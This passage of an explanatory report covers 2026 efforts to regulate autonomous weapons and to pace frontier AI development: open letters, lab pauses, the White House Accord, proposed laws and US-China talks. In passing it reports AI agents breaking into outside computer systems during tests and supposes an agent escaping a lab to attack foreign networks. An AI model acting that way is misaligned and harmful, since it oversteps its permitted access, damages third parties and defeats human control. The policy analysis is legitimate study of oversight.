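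Members met in November to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating a rulebook. Midway through the conference, 98 countries favoured binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States then proposed spending five years on nonbinding guidelines, as KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reported.

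On November 21, the diplomats announced a compromise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts can now draft rules and recommend whether to make them binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

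The experts now have to produce a text by a deadline, so this is more than another round of discussion. But the United States and Russia can still block the result.

Autonomous weapons are also harder to ban than blinding lasers. A drone that can find its own target keeps working when an enemy jams its radio link, so armies have a strong reason to want it. Autonomy is largely software, and an army could add it to a remotely controlled drone after inspectors had left. Small groups may be able to build such weapons too.

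When states cannot check who has a technology, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating its use instead. That would also be difficult with AI weapons, because investigators can often identify the drone after a strike, but the wreckage may not show whether a person approved the attack. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on targeting people would at least give armies a clearer rule than a general demand for human control.

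Countries that want a treaty could negotiate without the states that are blocking one. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Campaigners took a similar route with anti-personnel landmines, which most countries banned in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but it reduced the use and trade of mines. In 2025, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave it, because they feared a Russian attack and wanted mines again.

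## Attempts to slow the AI race

No government has yet agreed to limit how fast AI advances. People have tried to slow AI development with open letters, company pledges, pauses in training and diplomacy, mostly in the second half of 2026. To judge each attempt, it helps to ask whom it bound, what it limited, who could check compliance and what rivals did.

### The six-month letter of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

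The letter was not binding, and no lab announced a pause. Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, the same month. The proposed limit would also have been hard to apply. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, so a rival could not be sure which of its own models would count as more powerful. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but its competitors kept developing their models, and by March 2024 Google and Anthropic both had models that roughly matched GPT-4.

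Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of the time could not deceive people or act on their own to any significant degree, so he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about technical research, but governments could have used the time to write rules and develop ways to check compliance, which lab employees were still asking for three years later.

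### A request from inside the labs

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

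In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stressed that the statement asked for preparation and did not call for a slowdown. So people could sign it while disagreeing about whether a slowdown would ever be a good idea. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

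According to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI replied that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which left open when to start.

### Amodei's three steps and Trump's refusal

Amodei's answer, on September 12, was that the time had come. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and AI agents from several companies had broken into outside computer systems during tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed three steps:

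1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives outside experts the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier labs in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
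3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match that commitment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call to slow down. So did Musk, but he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Holding back releases would not address Amodei's main worry, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

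The leaders of four competing labs had endorsed pacing AI development within days, but none had said how fast it should go. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, warned in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

Trump rejected the idea on September 13. He told reporters in Ireland that America was leading China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible but that the people asking for them were "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and called the concerns "a hoax", according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

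Trump's refusal mattered because Amodei's second and third steps need the government. Trump also treated any slowdown as a threat to the American lead, although the estimates based on distillation suggest that a modest slowdown would use up only part of that lead.

### An accord with no speed limit

Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They committed themselves to four layers of control:

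- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" (quoted in Republic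 World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*).

The accord sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed, because each lab can still use as much computing power as it likes for capability research and still gains as much by getting ahead. The audits could still reduce risk by improving safety work. They might also help make a later agreement on speed possible, since Fudenberg and Koh's model implies that firms find it easier to keep a pact if outsiders can detect cheating before a firm releases an AI system. But for that to work, the auditors would have to report their findings to someone other than the company that hired them.

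Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, called it proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". On the day of the signing, OpenAI held its annual developer conference, where it presented products meant to make AI more capable and independent.

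### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, because this raises prices. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel even if its purpose was safety. Amodei therefore asked the US government for an antitrust waiver. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*.

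The law mainly obstructs private agreements among the leading labs to slow down. It does not stop a company from slowing down alone or Congress from imposing the same limit on every company. Companies that want to act before Congress does are therefore left to slow down alone, which achieves little in Gan's model.

An antitrust waiver calls for caution because outsiders would find it hard to tell whether companies had agreed to delay a model because it was dangerous or because it was expensive, and the companies would benefit in both cases. Limiting the waiver to agreements that a government agency had approved would reduce this danger. A law that set the limits directly would make the waiver unnecessary, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

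### Two companies pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. The company wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had "a real competitive cost" but did not give its length. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other labs were following comparable standards.

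Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It put off pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard before training a more powerful model. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to safety and security teams, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. The company had also repaired more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

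The six-week delay barely slows the frontier as a whole. Amodei wanted an extra year or two, and the smaller research projects Anthropic kept going will make up for some of the lost time. The delay is more interesting as a test of what restraint costs a company. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It risked disappointing its new shareholders, but its shares rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement.

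A broker's recommendation and the company's addition to a widely followed stock index may also have helped the shares that day. Investors may also have thought six weeks was too short to matter. But Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slower race could benefit the labs financially because each new model costs so much more than the last. If he is right, companies exaggerate when they describe slowing down as purely a sacrifice.

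Outsiders have limited ability to verify either pause. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A contract that large gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy. The article also objects to METR, a nonprofit that Amodei suggested for the role. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister.

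Amodei has long argued that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices. In his second essay, published with the delay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Rivals then become more interested in that practice. The events of 2026 partly support him. OpenAI matched the promise of embedded evaluators within a day, and two weeks later the accord extended a weaker form of outside auditing to all six signatories. But neither measure required anyone to slow down. When Anthropic delayed its training run, OpenAI responded within hours with a set of principles and announced no matching delay.

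### Putting limits into law

In his second essay, Amodei moves from voluntary steps to legislation. He wants companies to assess risks before they train a model, before they use it internally, and before they sell it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models and could block dangerous ones, and every frontier lab would have embedded evaluators. States could add stricter rules, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

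Two of Amodei's five principles deal with speed. One would limit recursive self-improvement by making a company wait, initially for about 60 to 90 days, before it used a significantly stronger model to develop the next one. A regulator could make the wait much longer, and there would be limited exemptions for safety work. The other would slow the development of the most capable models in general. Congress could cap the computing power labs use to improve capabilities, or bar labs from training and deploying models beyond a given level until they had adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second of these methods and would let a regulator set the levels.

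OpenAI's proposals, from the same day, also depend on capability thresholds. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each one. For the first threshold, it would have to show that people could still monitor what its models were doing. OpenAI also wants a limit on how much smarter than people AI becomes, and society could raise that limit as safety methods improve.

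OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. It is 1 divided by the geometric average of the probabilities that the model assigned to the words that came next. If the model assigned two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

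This number is hard to fake if everyone uses the same hidden text, but Pachocki acknowledges that labs calculate it differently, so their results are difficult to compare. A model can also get better at tasks through later training, or by working on each problem for longer, without getting better at predicting text. OpenAI has started publishing its own scores even though they are commercially sensitive. It has not proposed a penalty for labs that ignore a threshold or explained what the government's role should be.

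The AI Futures Project has worked out in more detail how a government might enforce a slowdown. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in the week after the employees' statement, the group sets out four options:

| Option | What each lab would have to do | How officials would check | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Use all its computing power to serve customers | Auditors inside the company | Labs could prepare training data for later |
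| Minimum shares | Spend at least 70% of its computing power on customers and 25% on published safety research | Auditors, helped by the published results | It gains most of its time early, when AI is less dangerous |
| Older models only | Automate AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier | Auditors look at what the models are doing | People may dispute what counts as AI research |
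| Risk limit | Keep its estimated risk of catastrophe below a maximum | Independent assessors with employee-level access | The estimates are matters of judgment |

The group would begin with the simplest option, then use either minimum shares or the rule about older models as it moved towards the risk limit. It thinks the government could require a basic slowdown today with almost no preparation.

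Much research improves both safety and capability, so an auditor would struggle to tell whether a lab was cheating. The requirement to publish safety research removes most of the reason to cheat, because competitors also benefit from any advance in capability that the lab funds. However, labs may keep their best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5 percent and raise it if the system worked.

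The nine-month rule is a stronger version of Amodei's waiting period, and it slows development most when AI is improving fastest. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's usefulness to researchers doubles every year. A nine-month-old model is then about 60 percent as useful as the newest one. If usefulness doubles every three months, the figure falls to 12.5 percent. With a 90-day wait, the corresponding figures are 84 and 50 percent. People who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly have less reason to object to such a rule, because they would expect it to slow development only a little.

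A risk limit comes closest to what the AI Futures Project wants, since it would reward a lab for using safer methods as well as for going slowly. But the group thinks much of the danger may be unavoidable. In its example, the source of Gan's figure, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed, and assessors could reduce it to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. The limit would then be roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours.

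The group also warns that a government could use risk estimates to punish a company it disliked. After the shutdown of Fable 5, this is a serious objection. Fixed shares of computing power are cruder, but they apply to every company equally.

### The case against pacing

Opponents of regulation argue that it is unnecessary because companies already have a strong reason to be careful, which is to keep their customers' trust. Huang said at the White House, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta welcomed the accord on similar grounds, saying the companies' commitments to internal controls and audits should give people more confidence that their technology would work as intended (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

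Sacks also told the labs that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that this was one reason they wanted to slow down. He said that if their unreleased models frightened them, they should slow down on their own and "stop pretending" they needed anyone else's permission.

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic lend some support to Sacks's position, since both companies acted without a law or a waiver. But they were responding to dangers they had already seen, and neither claimed that its pause was enough. Customers and courts also do much less to prevent a rare catastrophe than to prevent everyday harms. Huang has a financial interest, because Nvidia sells the chips that labs use to train new models.

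Another objection is that pacing would protect the current leaders. Sacks called Amodei's proposal an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which an industry leader helps write rules that burden its competitors more than itself. *The American Conservative* makes the same argument and predicts that costly rules would destroy young companies. It suggests that models anyone can download may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that strict rules could remove that threat.

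Amodei replies that the law should cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to set the threshold. Until they do, a start-up cannot know whether the law would apply to it.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is regulatory capture. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, and that businesses lose influence when an issue is prominent and much of the public distrusts the industry, as is the case with AI regulation. In October, someone leaked a draft AI bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress. Anthropic's promotion of the bill supports the suspicion that the company wants to write its own rules. After the leak, however, one of its chief lobbyists promised changes, including to the section on whether federal law would override state laws, which fits Tabarrok's argument that businesses lose influence under public scrutiny.

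Karpf objects to industry-led pacing for nearly the opposite reason to Sacks. He thinks technology companies pursue profit unless regulation changes their incentives, so he wants more government control and less trust in their leaders' promises. He and Tabarrok both favour making the decisions publicly through Congress instead of through an agreement among chief executives.

### Washington, Beijing and the Manchester Compact

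A law would bind only companies within reach of American courts. Efforts involving China have so far consisted of talks, and any account of them should separate what governments have written down from what their leaders have said.

The written commitments date from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is a summary of the results, not a signed treaty. As quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the summary lists a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) says the governments had not announced when the channel would start, which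 incidents would justify using it or what information they would share.

The leaders' statements differed. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

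In November, the two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

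Neither the American nor the Chinese government has accepted a limit on what it builds or how fast. A channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other could still be valuable. If an AI agent escaped from an American lab and attacked Chinese computers, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating it as a deliberate attack. But each side would have to rely on the other's word, and the channel would not slow the development of more capable agents.

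On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is an advantage over any coalition of democracies. But it works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. The four subjects Burnham listed do not include a limit on the speed of AI development, so the compact might resemble an international version of the White House Accord. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had asked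 for such a bill in September, but it may now have to wait until the United States and China agree.
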